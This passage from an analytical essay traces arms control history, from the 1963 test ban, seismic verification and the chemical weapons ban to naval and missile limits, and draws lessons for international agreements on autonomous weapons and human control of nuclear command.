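*Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006*, compiled by the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, lists tests by year. The table gives totals for the ten years before 1963 and the ten years after. There were 50 tests in 1963 itself. "Atmospheric" includes a few underwater explosions.

| Country | Atmospheric, 1953–62 | Underground, 1953–62 | Atmospheric, 1964–73 | Underground, 1964–73 |
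|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 180 | 88 | 0 | 389 |
| Soviet Union | 216 | 2 | 0 | 174 |
| Britain | 20 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| France | 4 | 2 | 37 | 8 |
| China | 0 | 0 | 14 | 1 |
| All | 420 | 94 | 51 | 575 |

The three original parties stopped atmospheric testing completely but continued testing underground, with about 57 explosions a year. They had averaged about 70 a year in the years before 1963 when no moratorium was in force. France and China never signed and continued atmospheric testing until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

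Burr and Montford argue that the treaty helped the superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine. This fits the Soviet figures, which rose from 2 underground tests in one decade to 174 in the next. It fits the American figures less well, because the United States held 57 underground tests in 1962, more than in any year after the treaty. American laboratories had started to improve their underground methods in 1961, before the treaty existed, partly in case atmospheric tests were banned.

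The UN's scientific committee on radiation estimates that the average person's yearly dose from fallout peaked in 1963, then fell quickly, and was about a twentieth of the peak by 2000. An underground explosion releases very little radioactivity if the rock contains it, according to the United Nations, but some tests vented into the air. Records from the National Security Archive (2013) show that both American and Soviet tests vented after 1963, and that the two governments tacitly agreed not to publicise it. Newspapers no longer had mushroom clouds to show and had much less to report about contamination.

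About 200,000 people joined Easter marches against nuclear weapons in 1962, and by 1964, the year after the treaty, the number had risen to half a million in twenty countries. Protest declined steeply only from the middle of the decade. Peace Magazine says this happened because activists were tired, many people believed that the treaty and better relations with Moscow had ended the danger, and the Vietnam War drew campaigners away.

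American opinion shifted earlier. Gallup figures reproduced in the Wisconsin Historical Society's *Living Under a Mushroom Cloud* put concern about nuclear war at 64 per cent in 1959 and 16 per cent in 1964. The peaceful end of the Cuban crisis also falls between the two polls, so they can't show how much of the drop the treaty caused. The historian Paul Boyer describes the following years in *From Activism to Apathy* (1984). A passage quoted in FPIF's *when the left turned its back on nuclear disarmament* considers the "most reassuring answer", that people worried less because the danger had shrunk, and then contrasts the record of treaties with what was happening to the weapons themselves.

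### From 150 kilotons to zero

The superpowers took eleven years to agree on any limit on underground tests. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed in 1974, capped them at 150 kilotons, ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Military laboratories could do most of what they wanted below that level. A companion treaty in 1976 applied the same cap to single nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals, so that nobody could pass off a large weapons test as engineering. It also gave each side the right to send observers to some large groups of such explosions by the other. The Soviet Union thus accepted, on paper and in a narrow set of cases, the foreign observers Khrushchev had refused.

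Neither treaty entered into force until 1990. The threshold treaty was stuck in the Senate under Ronald Reagan amid accusations of Soviet cheating, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* In the meantime, both governments said they would respect the cap.

The most serious attempt at a full ban between 1963 and the 1990s began in 1977 under President Jimmy Carter. Declassified papers at the National Security Archive show that Carter's secretary of state and arms control chief still saw a ban as "a central element" of efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Moscow made substantial concessions, agreeing to suspend its peaceful nuclear explosions, allow special seismic stations on its territory, and accept inspections on request, with a right to refuse. But the talks failed after the American weapons laboratories argued that they needed tests to keep the arsenal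 reliable and relations broke down over Afghanistan. In 1982 Reagan decided not to resume negotiations.

Those talks are important evidence about 1963. If inspections had been the only real obstacle, Soviet readiness to discuss them should have brought a treaty much closer. Once the Soviet government was ready to discuss inspections, the American desire to keep testing became much easier to see.

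In 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped nuclear testing for a year and a half, but the United States did not follow. States without nuclear weapons then tried to amend the 1963 treaty to ban underground tests as well. Article II lets any party propose an amendment, and a third of the parties can require a conference to consider it. The conference met in New York in January 1991, but an amendment needed the consent of all three original parties, and the United States opposed it. The delegates voted only to keep the matter under consultation.

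The obstacles gave way within two years of that conference, mostly for unrelated reasons. Moscow started another moratorium in 1991 as the Cold War was ending. The US Congress imposed one in 1992 and told the government to seek a full ban. *30 years later* (Hall, 2026) reports that the General Assembly voted unanimously in November 1993 to give the task of negotiating a ban to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. The talks opened in January 1994 and sped up after states extended the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely in 1995. China and France each insisted on a last series of tests. The Conference decides by consensus, so India's objection kept it from adopting the text in August 1996. Supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September.

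President Bill Clinton signed the comprehensive ban two weeks later with the pen Kennedy had used for the 1963 treaty, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Clinton also offered the military new safeguards, the main one being to replace test explosions with computer simulation and laboratory experiments. The Senate still rejected the treaty in 1999.

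### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

An underground explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, while in an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other. The explosion therefore sends out strong compression waves and comparatively weak surface waves, while an earthquake of similar size usually produces much stronger surface waves. Seismologists compare the strength of the two kinds of wave to tell explosions from earthquakes. They also estimate depth, because many earthquakes start far deeper than engineers could drill. They can then estimate the explosion's size from the strength of the signal and the type of rock.

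Governments paid for much of this knowledge during the test ban talks. From 1959 the US defence department ran a research programme called VELA, which equipped seismic stations around the world. By mid-1962 VELA scientists had found that the Soviet Union had fewer tremors that could be mistaken for explosions than the Air Force had estimated, and that the same explosion gives a stronger signal in some rocks than in others. After 1963, scientists could practise detection on hundreds of underground tests. This was an unintended benefit of the partial treaty, which pushed Soviet tests underground, the one environment where monitoring needed to improve.

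Scientists also learned to work across the political divide. In 1976, on a Swedish initiative, governments set up an expert group in Geneva to plan an exchange of seismic data. The group kept working when the political talks stopped and ran trials with a growing number of countries. In 1986 American seismologists made a private agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences and installed instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Two years later the two governments held the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each side measured one of the other's nuclear explosions on site. They used the results to write the verification rules that allowed the 1974 threshold treaty to enter into force.

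The monitoring system for the comprehensive ban grew out of this work. It records seismic waves and sound in the oceans and the air, and samples the atmosphere for radioactive traces. The planned number of seismic stations, 170, happens to equal the number of control posts that the experts proposed in 1958. Burr and Montford wrote in 2003 that the system could detect tests above one kiloton in any environment with high probability.

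This is the saving *s* from the bargaining model. It was large, but the 1963 treaty produced only part of it. Much of it came from VELA, which began before the treaty, and from the 1974 threshold, which gave governments a reason to measure the size of explosions as well as detect them.

### Why the full ban took so long

*Comprehensive Test Ban*, an official history that the US arms control agency wrote under President Lyndon Johnson, calls a full ban "impossible" in 1963 because the two sides disagreed about verifying underground tests. The rest of the record supports that judgment, although the gap of two inspections makes it sound too strong. Khrushchev had withdrawn even his offer of three inspections. The Joint Chiefs accepted the partial treaty only in return for a promise of aggressive underground testing, which a full ban would have ruled out. Burr and Montford also doubt that a compromise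 on the number of inspections would have been enough. If the two sides missed an opportunity, it was more likely in the spring of 1960, before the partial treaty could have been an obstacle to a full ban.

A full ban that was out of reach in 1963 might have been possible in 1968 or 1977, and the partial treaty could still have delayed it. Those who believe it did point to the loss of public pressure. Fallout had made ordinary people care about tests, and the treaty removed most of the fallout. If strontium had still been in children's milk in 1968, governments would have found it harder to let the subject drop.

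But that pressure was already at its strongest between 1958 and 1963, and it did not produce a full ban. It got governments to stop the tests that people could see and feared. More years of the same pressure might well have led to the same partial treaty later, after many more atmospheric tests. The marches also grew until 1964, which doesn't fit a simple story in which the treaty relieved public pressure. I would give that effect more weight if large numbers of campaigners had been demanding an end to underground tests before the treaty and had stopped afterwards.

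Supporters of small steps can cite the 1996 treaty's preamble, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, which notes the "aspirations" of the parties in 1963 to end all tests for all time. The amendment conference was possible only because the 1963 treaty provided for it. For three decades, diplomats who wanted a full ban could remind three nuclear powers of their promise.

The treaty's other parties could hardly make the three governments keep their promise to seek a full ban. The three had also been negotiating a full ban since 1958, before they made the promise, and would not have forgotten the goal without it. When talks succeeded, the main causes were the end of the Cold War, domestic politics in Washington and weapons designers' reduced need for tests after more than a thousand of them. An attempt to use the treaty's amendment procedure failed in 1991 because amendments required the consent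 of all three governments.

The partial treaty therefore probably did not cause most of the 33-year delay. It may have slowed progress towards a full ban somewhat between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s, when few people outside government were asking for one. The later, more technical agreements did more to bring a full ban closer than the promise in the preamble did. Even if the partial treaty caused some delay, the fallout it prevented counts in its favour.

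### The comprehensive ban in late 2026

The 1996 treaty has still not entered into force. It needs ratification by 44 named states that had nuclear reactors when they negotiated it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed without ratifying. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the American position. Other states have kept joining, and Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reported in September that a 179th state had recently ratified.

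Most nuclear powers have nonetheless behaved as if the ban applied. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly tested since 1996, and no country has since 2017, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*.

That restraint is now in doubt. In autumn 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (2025) that a different department conducts nuclear tests, and that later statements by senior officials did not make clear whether Trump meant explosions or missile flights. Experts cited in Losey's *Experts* (2025) warned that other countries would respond to American explosions with their own and so catch up on knowledge the United States already has. In September 2026 Moscow said that American preparations would force it to respond (RT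 en Español, *Rusia ante preparativos de EE.UU. para ensayos nucleares*, 2026).

Washington justifies its position by accusing China and Russia of secretly conducting very small nuclear tests. The main allegation against China concerns a tremor near the Lop Nur test site in June 2020. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) calls the seismic data on it inconclusive. A state can muffle a small nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an experiment in which American scientists imitated such a explosion with conventional explosives to learn how to detect one.

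As in 1963, the argument is about how to tell small underground explosions from other events. The 1996 treaty provides for short-notice inspections that could help settle it, but only once the treaty is in force. As a stopgap, the United States, Britain and France proposed talks in May 2026 on ways to detect tests of any size, Kimball (2026) reports in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*.

If the moratorium ends, the 1963 treaty would still bar the United States and Russia from testing in the open air, and the 1974 treaty would still cap their underground tests at 150 kilotons. A narrow agreement can therefore keep some limits in place when a broader one fails.

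### Autonomous weapons leave no fallout

Fallout reached families in the testing countries during peacetime, and scientists could measure it in their food. Autonomous weapons mostly kill people in war zones, and the bodies and wreckage rarely show whether a person or a program selected the target. Campaigners for a general rule of human control therefore have a weaker source of public pressure than the test ban movement had, and there is less of that pressure for a narrow agreement to reduce.

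The limited pressure for a general rule of human control depends heavily on one image, a machine hunting a human being. A ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons would address that fear, much as the 1963 treaty addressed fear of the mushroom cloud by banning atmospheric tests. Autonomous attacks on vehicles and buildings could then continue with less attention. A pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons is less comparable to the 1963 treaty because it addresses a fear about the future rather than a visible harm.

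The 1963 negotiators also banned only the tests that each side could detect from its own territory. Neither narrow agreement on AI is limited to what outsiders can detect, because they cannot observe launch procedures or a drone's software settings. States would have to accept uncertainty about compliance, which the United States refused to do for underground tests.

Negotiators on military AI cannot count on science to make verification easier in the way seismology did for nuclear tests. Seismic waves cross borders, so other states can record them without permission, and earthquakes gave researchers plenty of data for comparison. The records of a drone's attack stay with the state that launched it. The Joint Verification Experiment is therefore a more promising model than the seismograph. Two armies could fly a drone on a test range, hand over agreed parts of its log, and test whether the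 other side's experts can tell whether an operator or the software chose the target. They could do this before agreeing on any rule, as American seismologists did in Kazakhstan.

The safeguards should carry over quite directly to military AI agreements. A defence ministry asked to give up anti-personnel systems may want guaranteed money for the autonomous weapons it can keep. Supporters of a general rule would do well to offer something like the fourth safeguard by paying for tamper-proof logs and the means to examine them.

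A full ban eventually became easier for the superpowers to accept, but only after they had learned most of what they wanted from some 1,700 tests. Armies are at a much earlier stage with autonomous weapons. If they too accept a general rule only when they have little left to learn, they will have done much of that learning in wars.

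## What carries a first agreement into a second

The parties to the Partial Test Ban Treaty promised in its preamble to keep negotiating towards a full ban, but they set no deadline and planned no meeting to check on progress. The promise achieved little for three decades. Drafters have stronger devices, such as a continuation clause, which commits the parties to negotiate a further agreement and is backed by a deadline or a review meeting. They can also write definitions that a later treaty can reuse, start joint technical work on verification, and let reluctant states join late. The biological weapons treaty of 1972 is a good test because its drafters used several of these devices and a chemical weapons treaty followed 21 years later.

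### Splitting biological from chemical weapons

The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of poison gas and biological weapons in war but let states make and store both. Some 40 states also reserved the right to use gas against anyone who used it first. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with the two kinds of weapon separately, and a year later it offered a draft treaty on biological weapons alone. The United States supported this. According to the U.S. Department of State's official account of the 1972 treaty, the United States reasoned that biological weapons presented "less intractable problems", since many countries kept gas to deter a gas attack and would want reliable assurance that others had given theirs up.

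*The projected chemical weapons convention*, a guide produced around 1989 by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, gives some grounds for doubting this argument. Military planners thought biological weapons too unpredictable to be of much use, and President Richard Nixon had already renounced them in November 1969. The planners saw more value in gas and were reluctant to part with it. Washington therefore gave up little by agreeing to the first treaty, as nuclear powers do today by making the nuclear pledge.

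The Soviet Union wanted a single treaty and warned that a separate one might intensify the chemical arms race. A considerable number of states feared that no chemical ban would follow. Moscow dropped its objection in March 1971, and the treaty opened for signature in April 1972. To reassure the doubters, the drafters included four provisions, which UNIDIR lists:

- The preamble describes the treaty as a "first possible step" towards a chemical ban.
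- Article IX commits each party "to continue negotiations in good faith with a view to reaching early agreement" on one.
- Article XII provides for a conference after five years, which must review those negotiations.
- Article V sets up consultations, in which parties can press for a chemical ban.

This did not satisfy everyone. China's representative called the treaty a "sham" and criticised it for leaving out chemical weapons.

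### Why the chemical ban took 21 years

Delegations in Geneva submitted some 60 working papers on chemical weapons between 1972 and 1978, according to Kenyon in *Chemical Weapons in the Twentieth Century* (2000). The Soviet bloc's draft treaty adapted the text of the biological weapons treaty and provided for no international inspections. Western states insisted on on-site inspections, which the Soviet bloc regarded as a cover for spying.

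In 1974 Japan tried to build the later steps into the treaty itself. Under its draft, states would accept a general ban but could exempt certain chemicals for the time being, then shorten the list of exemptions as verification improved. American and Soviet negotiators chose instead to aim for a comprehensive ban from the start. Their talks ran from 1976 to 1980 and ended as relations deteriorated, but they settled several points that later went into the final treaty, including a ten-year period for destroying stocks.

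Meanwhile, states kept arming themselves with chemical weapons. At the end of the Cold War the Soviet Union held 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents and the United States 29,000. Iraq used gas against Iran from 1983.

In April 1984, a month after a UN report confirmed the use of gas in that war, US Vice-President George Bush presented a draft treaty with inspections that governments could not refuse. The Soviet Union immediately dismissed it, according to a chronology by FAS, an American scientists' organisation, but delegates based their joint text on it. In August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted mandatory inspections. From 1989 the United States, the Soviet Union and others ran trial inspections at their own chemical plants to work out procedures that industry could accept.

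The two powers still wanted to keep some gas. In June 1990 Bush, by then president, and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to reduce their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each and later to 500, and to let a conference decide about the rest. American troops then faced an Iraqi army known to have chemical weapons in the Gulf War. In May 1991 Bush's *Statement on Chemical Weapons* (1991) committed the United States to destroying all its chemical weapons within ten years of the treaty's entry into force, and to giving up retaliation with gas once the treaty took effect. It also called for a target date for finishing the talks, a step Washington took only after deciding that it wanted the treaty. Negotiators completed the text sixteen months later, and 130 states signed it in January 1993.

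### How much the clause contributed

Article IX had the same wording when the bilateral talks ended in 1980 as when the treaty was finished in 1992, so it can't explain the later progress. Inspections were the main obstacle, and progress came after the Soviet government stopped objecting to them. Walker (2022), a former British official, writes in *The Chemical Weapons Convention was a long time in the making* that the end of the Cold War helped "in part". The Soviet leaders made their concession two years before the Berlin Wall fell, but their policies were already ending the Cold War. Iraq's gas attacks, above all the massacre of Kurds at Halabja in 1988, gave governments a further reason to finish.

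The clause may still have helped a little. The superpowers announced bilateral talks two years after signing it, and the preamble of the Chemical Weapons Convention, as published by NTI, refers to the objective in Article IX. But the Geneva conference had put chemical weapons on its agenda in 1968, before the clause existed, and Iraq's use of them would probably have kept them there without the clause.

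The 1972 definition had a clearer effect. It covers biological agents "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification, so a laboratory may keep a small sample for vaccine research but not a large stock. Kenyon calls the 1972 text an important starting point for deciding what a chemical treaty should cover. The 1993 treaty also defines a chemical weapon by purpose and quantity, and Walker points out that this lets it cover chemicals not yet discovered. Such a definition would suit autonomous weapons better than a list of hardware, since the same drone can serve both permitted and prohibited purposes.

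The biological treaty had no inspections, so it gave chemical negotiators nothing to build on for verification. They drew instead on nuclear safeguards and American–Soviet arms treaties. States spent the late 1990s negotiating a verification protocol for the biological treaty, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. By then it was known that the Soviet Union had run a vast secret biological weapons programme after signing the treaty.

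Negotiating the chemical and biological bans separately probably did little harm to the chemical ban, since a joint treaty with inspections would have had to wait for the same Soviet concession. It may have hurt the biological ban more, by leaving it without the inspections that a joint treaty might have included. A nuclear pledge without definitions or checks could likewise stay weak while states work out better rules for other weapons.

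### Nearly the same promise in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Article VI of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) commits its parties "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. Jean Pascal Zanders, in *NPT Article VI and BTWC Article IX*, points out that this clause closely resembles Article IX of the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention (BTWC). Neither has a deadline. He also notes that, despite the duty to negotiate, several parties to the BTWC developed and produced chemical weapons in the meantime.

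The promise to negotiate on chemical weapons led to a ban in 21 years, while the one on nuclear weapons still hasn't after 58. The two promises are worded so similarly that wording can't explain most of the difference. The most likely explanation is how much governments value the weapons. Armies disagreed about whether gas was useful, whereas nuclear powers regard their arsenals as vital. The United States and Russia made deep cuts to their nuclear arsenals after the Cold War, but New START, the last treaty limiting them, expired in February 2026.

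The NPT once had an effective deadline. After its first 25 years, the parties had to decide whether to extend it. In 1995 the nuclear powers badly wanted a permanent extension, and to get it they accepted commitments that included finishing a comprehensive test ban by 1996. Negotiators met that date. But because the extension was permanent, states without nuclear weapons could not threaten to withhold an extension again.

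They have since relied on review conferences every five years, and the last three have failed. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) reports that at the 2026 conference the five recognised nuclear powers forced out every passage that would have committed them to begin disarmament negotiations. The five powers seem to have resisted even a stronger duty to report. Earlier drafts required them to present national reports for open discussion in every review cycle. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) describes how the final draft limited this to the next cycle, dropped the discussion and moved the presentation to a "private plenary". The conference adopted neither version, and the next conference is in 2031. Review conferences give critics a regular chance to complain, but under the consensus rule the governments they complain about can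 also change the text.

### Joining in stages

The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which made Latin America and the Caribbean a nuclear-weapon-free zone, dealt with reluctant states differently. It would enter into force only after every state in the region and the outside powers concerned had ratified, but any state could waive this condition and apply the treaty to itself at once.

The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean, let each state waive the conditions for its entry into force. Mexico and most of its neighbours did so. Brazil and Chile ratified without the waiver, so the treaty did not yet bind them, and Argentina signed without ratifying. All three became full parties in 1994, after civilian governments had replaced military ones and the members had amended the rules on inspections. Cuba completed the zone by ratifying in 2002. *Latin America's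 Long Game* (Anduiza, 2026) connects this record with the region's current campaign to keep AI out of nuclear command.

The waiver let willing states start applying the treaty without weakening it to suit Brazil and Argentina. It did not persuade those two to join, but when their politics changed, they had a working treaty to join. A general rule of human control could have a similar waiver. However, Tlatelolco's early members gave up weapons they did not have, and the two countries most able to build a bomb stayed out for 27 years. Armies could develop autonomous weapons much further over a similar period.

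### What the current AI texts contain

| Feature | Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Resolution 80/23, 2025 | REAIM documents, 2023–26 | CCW mandate for 2027–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise of further talks | None | Calls for common understandings in disarmament forums | Further summits, no treaty talks | Work on an instrument, legal force undecided |
| Deadline or review | None | On the Assembly's 2026 agenda | No fixed review | Ends in 2028 |
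| Shared definitions | None | None yet | None for human control | A description of autonomous weapons, but no agreed standard of control |
| Work on verification | None | Invites states to explain their practice | No joint programme | Control measures, but no system for checking them |
| Room to join later | No procedure | None needed, as it binds nobody | Any state can endorse | States could choose whether to accept a protocol |

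The Biden–Xi statement has none of the five features, although it involves two of the states that matter most. Resolution 80/23 has more of them, but no nuclear power supports it. The REAIM summits are easy to join, but Kimball notes that they lack American, Russian and Chinese support and cover so many subjects that they can do little about AI in nuclear weapons systems.

The CCW mandate looks best on paper because it has an end date and a text to work from. Løvold reports that the October proposal would have had states complete a "draft protocol" by 2028, but the adopted mandate keeps the year without that commitment. It leaves the expert group to recommend whether the text should be binding, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun. The group could therefore finish on time and still produce only another voluntary text.

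Supporters of a general rule will also have less leverage in 2028 than states without nuclear weapons had in 1995, when the nuclear powers needed the NPT extended and made promises to get the extension. In 2028 the supporters will be the ones who need another mandate, and because decisions require consensus, the United States or Russia can refuse one and lose little by doing so.

### A binding pledge, and what it would mean

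Several proposals would turn the scattered nuclear pledges into a firmer commitment. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, calls for a formal promise by the major nuclear powers, ideally in a binding agreement. Greene (2023), in *AI Nuclear Weapons Catastrophe Can Be Avoided*, wants the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to lead talks on a ban on developing semi-autonomous and fully autonomous nuclear weapons. He argues that national promises depend on circumstances, and imagines the Pentagon dropping its pledge in 2050 after Russia and China have automated part of their forces.

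The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025) offers a more modest version. The AI safety organisation wrote it with an Indian think tank after three years of meetings between experts from the five powers. The framework suggests that the five leaders issue a short joint statement that also authorises officials to work out the details. This would give the pledge the continuation clause that Biden and Xi left out of theirs.

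States without nuclear weapons have also objected to carrying the nuclear pledge into a broader text. The first draft of the US Political Declaration on military AI, in 2023, included a promise of human control over nuclear use, but the United States removed it when seeking other countries' support. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports that officials from states without nuclear weapons feared the promise might legitimise a human decision to use them. The attempt failed because of states that want stricter rules. A clause like the one in resolution 80/23, stating that human control is no substitute for disarmament, might have eased their worry, but the nuclear powers would have been less likely to accept it.

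A binding pledge would also have to define human control. Greene describes Perimeter, a Soviet system designed to retaliate if a nuclear attack had killed the leadership. Once a human had activated it, sensors looked for signs of an attack. If they found any and the top command did not answer, a designated official would decide whether to launch. Greene calls this semi-autonomous, so his ban would cover it. A Russian diplomat could reply that a human still made the decision, which is all that the shorter pledges require.

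China and the United States define even "nuclear command, control and communications" differently. Su and colleagues found that in China the term refers mainly to the software and applications of technical command systems, while the American definition also includes the infrastructure for warning, planning and directing forces. The Future of Life Institute proposes adding AI terms to a nuclear glossary that the five powers wrote together. This work seems technical enough to continue when relations are bad, but Russia has argued that talks on rules for AI are premature because states lack a common understanding. If Russia also avoids the talks that would produce that understanding, it can keep making this argument indefinitely.

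Su and colleagues suggest discussing human control over nuclear weapons separately from autonomous weapons. This would probably make a nuclear agreement easier, because the United States already applies a stricter standard to nuclear weapons than to conventional ones. It would also make the agreement less useful as a step towards a general rule. Negotiators could partly offset this by asking the same questions in both talks, such as what information the human needs and whether someone can still stop the attack, even if the answers differ.

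### Published policies and "firebreaks"

Resolution 80/23 calls for published policies, and Kimball would add independent audits and regular reports to a standing group of experts. Some openness is possible, since India published an outline of its nuclear command structure in 2003 and the United States describes parts of its own. But governments fear that details would help an enemy attack the system, and the Future of Life Institute concedes that transparency about algorithms may be "utopian" among rivals. The nuclear powers weakened ordinary reporting at the NPT conference, which suggests that they would resist audits much harder.

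Kimball's other proposal is technical talks on "firebreaks", barriers in command systems that block any step towards nuclear use until a human approves it. Software that detects missiles, for instance, would have no physical connection to the equipment that sends launch orders. The Future of Life Institute recommends the same separation. A government could accept it without revealing its algorithms, though other governments would still have to accept much without proof. The separation would also not stop a leader from approving a launch because of a false alarm.

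Firebreaks are nonetheless the most promising of these ideas for extending an agreement to conventional weapons, because nuclear and conventional systems are becoming harder to separate. The Pentagon plans to integrate its nuclear and conventional command networks, and Kimball warns that a cyberattack on the conventional side could then look like an attack on the nuclear arsenal. Drones raise a similar problem, as Su and colleagues report that AI-guided Ukrainian drones have damaged Russian early-warning radars and strategic bombers. Nuclear powers that discuss how to stop machines from starting a nuclear war would have good reason to discuss autonomous attacks on such targets too.

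That could lead to a rule that a human must approve any attack on another state's nuclear forces or warning systems, whatever weapon carries it out. Such a rule would still be narrow, and it would not protect infantry or passengers in a pickup. But it would require human control over how conventional weapons select individual targets, which none of the nuclear pledges does. The main objection would come from states that see cheap drones as their best means of threatening a nuclear-armed enemy. Ukraine would have little reason to accept extra limits on attacking the bombers that Russia uses against Ukrainian cities.

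## How a limit on one weapon shifts competition and lends acceptance to others

A narrow agreement limits one weapon and leaves others unrestricted. States may then put more effort into the others, an effect called displacement. For instance, if they cannot build more battleships, they can use the shipyards for cruisers. The agreement may also make the remaining weapons look lawful and normal, which is called implied permission. A minister can defend a drone that attacks vehicles by pointing out that governments considered such weapons and chose not to ban them.

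Either effect can occur without the other, so each needs its own evidence. Evidence of displacement would be budgets and production rising faster in the unrestricted category than they did before the agreement. Evidence of implied permission would be officials citing the agreement when they defend other weapons, and fewer people objecting to those weapons.

The effects also change the prospects of a broader rule. Displacement raises C in the bargaining model, because it gives armies more to lose from such a rule. It can also raise B, because the new competition can become so expensive that governments gain more from ending it. Implied permission lowers B, because a government earns less credit for giving up a weapon that few people object to.

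### How the nuclear taboo made other weapons acceptable

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald gives the best account of implied permission. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999), she argues that the United States has refrained from using nuclear weapons since 1945 partly because using them became taboo, even against enemies that could not strike back in kind. The taboo also sorted weapons into unacceptable "weapons of mass destruction" and usable "conventional" ones. Tannenwald calls the indirect results of such sorting "permissive effects". A strong norm draws attention to one practice and so shields others from criticism.

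People had to create the division between nuclear and other weapons. Tannenwald (2005) notes in *Stigmatizing the Bomb* that many American leaders in the 1950s expected nuclear weapons to become "just another weapon". Protest movements, the United Nations and states without nuclear weapons did much to establish the taboo against using them, while the US government resisted it.

Tannenwald's main example of a permissive effect is the 1991 Gulf War. American leaders hardly considered using nuclear weapons, but the coalition used fuel-air explosives, which military officials compared to a small nuclear explosion. The coalition also destroyed Iraq's electricity and water systems, and vast numbers of civilians died from disease and from lack of food, water and medical care. Officials generally explained that conventional forces could do equivalent damage without the moral "downside" of nuclear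 weapons.

These explanations are good evidence that the taboo made other weapons easier to defend, but weaker evidence that it caused the bombing. Air forces had attacked power stations and whole cities before nuclear weapons existed, and without the taboo the United States might have done more damage in Iraq.

A ban on one weapon can also stigmatize similar ones. CNAS connects the 1899 ban on expanding bullets to the 1868 ban on exploding ones, and modern bans on chemical and biological weapons to ancient rules against poison. Whether a weapon outside a ban gains or loses acceptance seems to depend on how people classify it. Expanding bullets looked like a variety of the banned kind, whereas fuel-air explosives were non-nuclear weapons, which people had come to see as normal because of the nuclear taboo.

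### From battleships to cruisers

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. The U.S. Navy gives the ratio between the American, British and Japanese fleets as 5:5:3. The treaty limited cruisers, which are smaller and faster, to 10,000 tons each but did not limit their number, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*.

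The United States had also wanted to apply the ratio to other classes of ship, but failed because France resisted. This suited Britain, since one of its admirals, John Jellicoe, had concluded that the British Empire needed seventy cruisers, and the treaty did not stop Britain from having them.

Pen & Sword's *Warships After Washington* reports that navies put more emphasis on large cruisers once they had no new battleships to build for a decade. The maximum size allowed soon became the standard, since no admiral wanted ships weaker than a rival's. Britain could not afford seventy cruisers of 10,000 tons with eight-inch guns, so it sought lower limits at Geneva in 1927 and again at London in 1930, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. Britain had wanted many cruisers before the Washington treaty, so the treaty probably did more to increase their size than their number.

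The Geneva conference failed, but the London conference limited all the main classes of warship. The table combines figures from the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2019) and EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*.

| 1930 limit | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 18 ships | 15 ships | 12 ships |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 tons | 192,200 tons | 100,450 tons |
| Destroyers | 150,000 tons | 150,000 tons | 105,500 tons |
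| Submarines | 52,700 tons | 52,700 tons | 52,700 tons |

The negotiators had learned from the cruiser race. They limited the size and guns of destroyers so that no navy could build a larger ship and call it a destroyer. They were less careful with light cruisers, which could carry guns no larger than 6.1 inches but could still displace 10,000 tons. The United States then built large light cruisers, such as USS Brooklyn.

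The gap in the 1922 treaty therefore led to a race and gave governments a reason to negotiate again. Naval Gazing, however, gives most of the credit to their determination not to repeat the failure at Geneva and to the Depression, which left them short of money.

The wider limits lasted only six years. France and Italy never accepted the tonnage limits of 1930, and Japan left the system at the end of 1936 because it wanted equality with the United States and Britain. Extending the limits to cruisers and destroyers did not address that complaint and may have made it worse, since Japan now had lower limits than either country on more kinds of ship.

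### Missile launchers and warheads

Half a century after the Washington treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers in their Interim Agreement of 1972, known as SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. It froze land-based intercontinental missiles at 1,054 silos for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union, and capped submarine launch tubes at 710 and 950, respectively. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* points out that the agreement did not cover bombers or the number of warheads on each missile.

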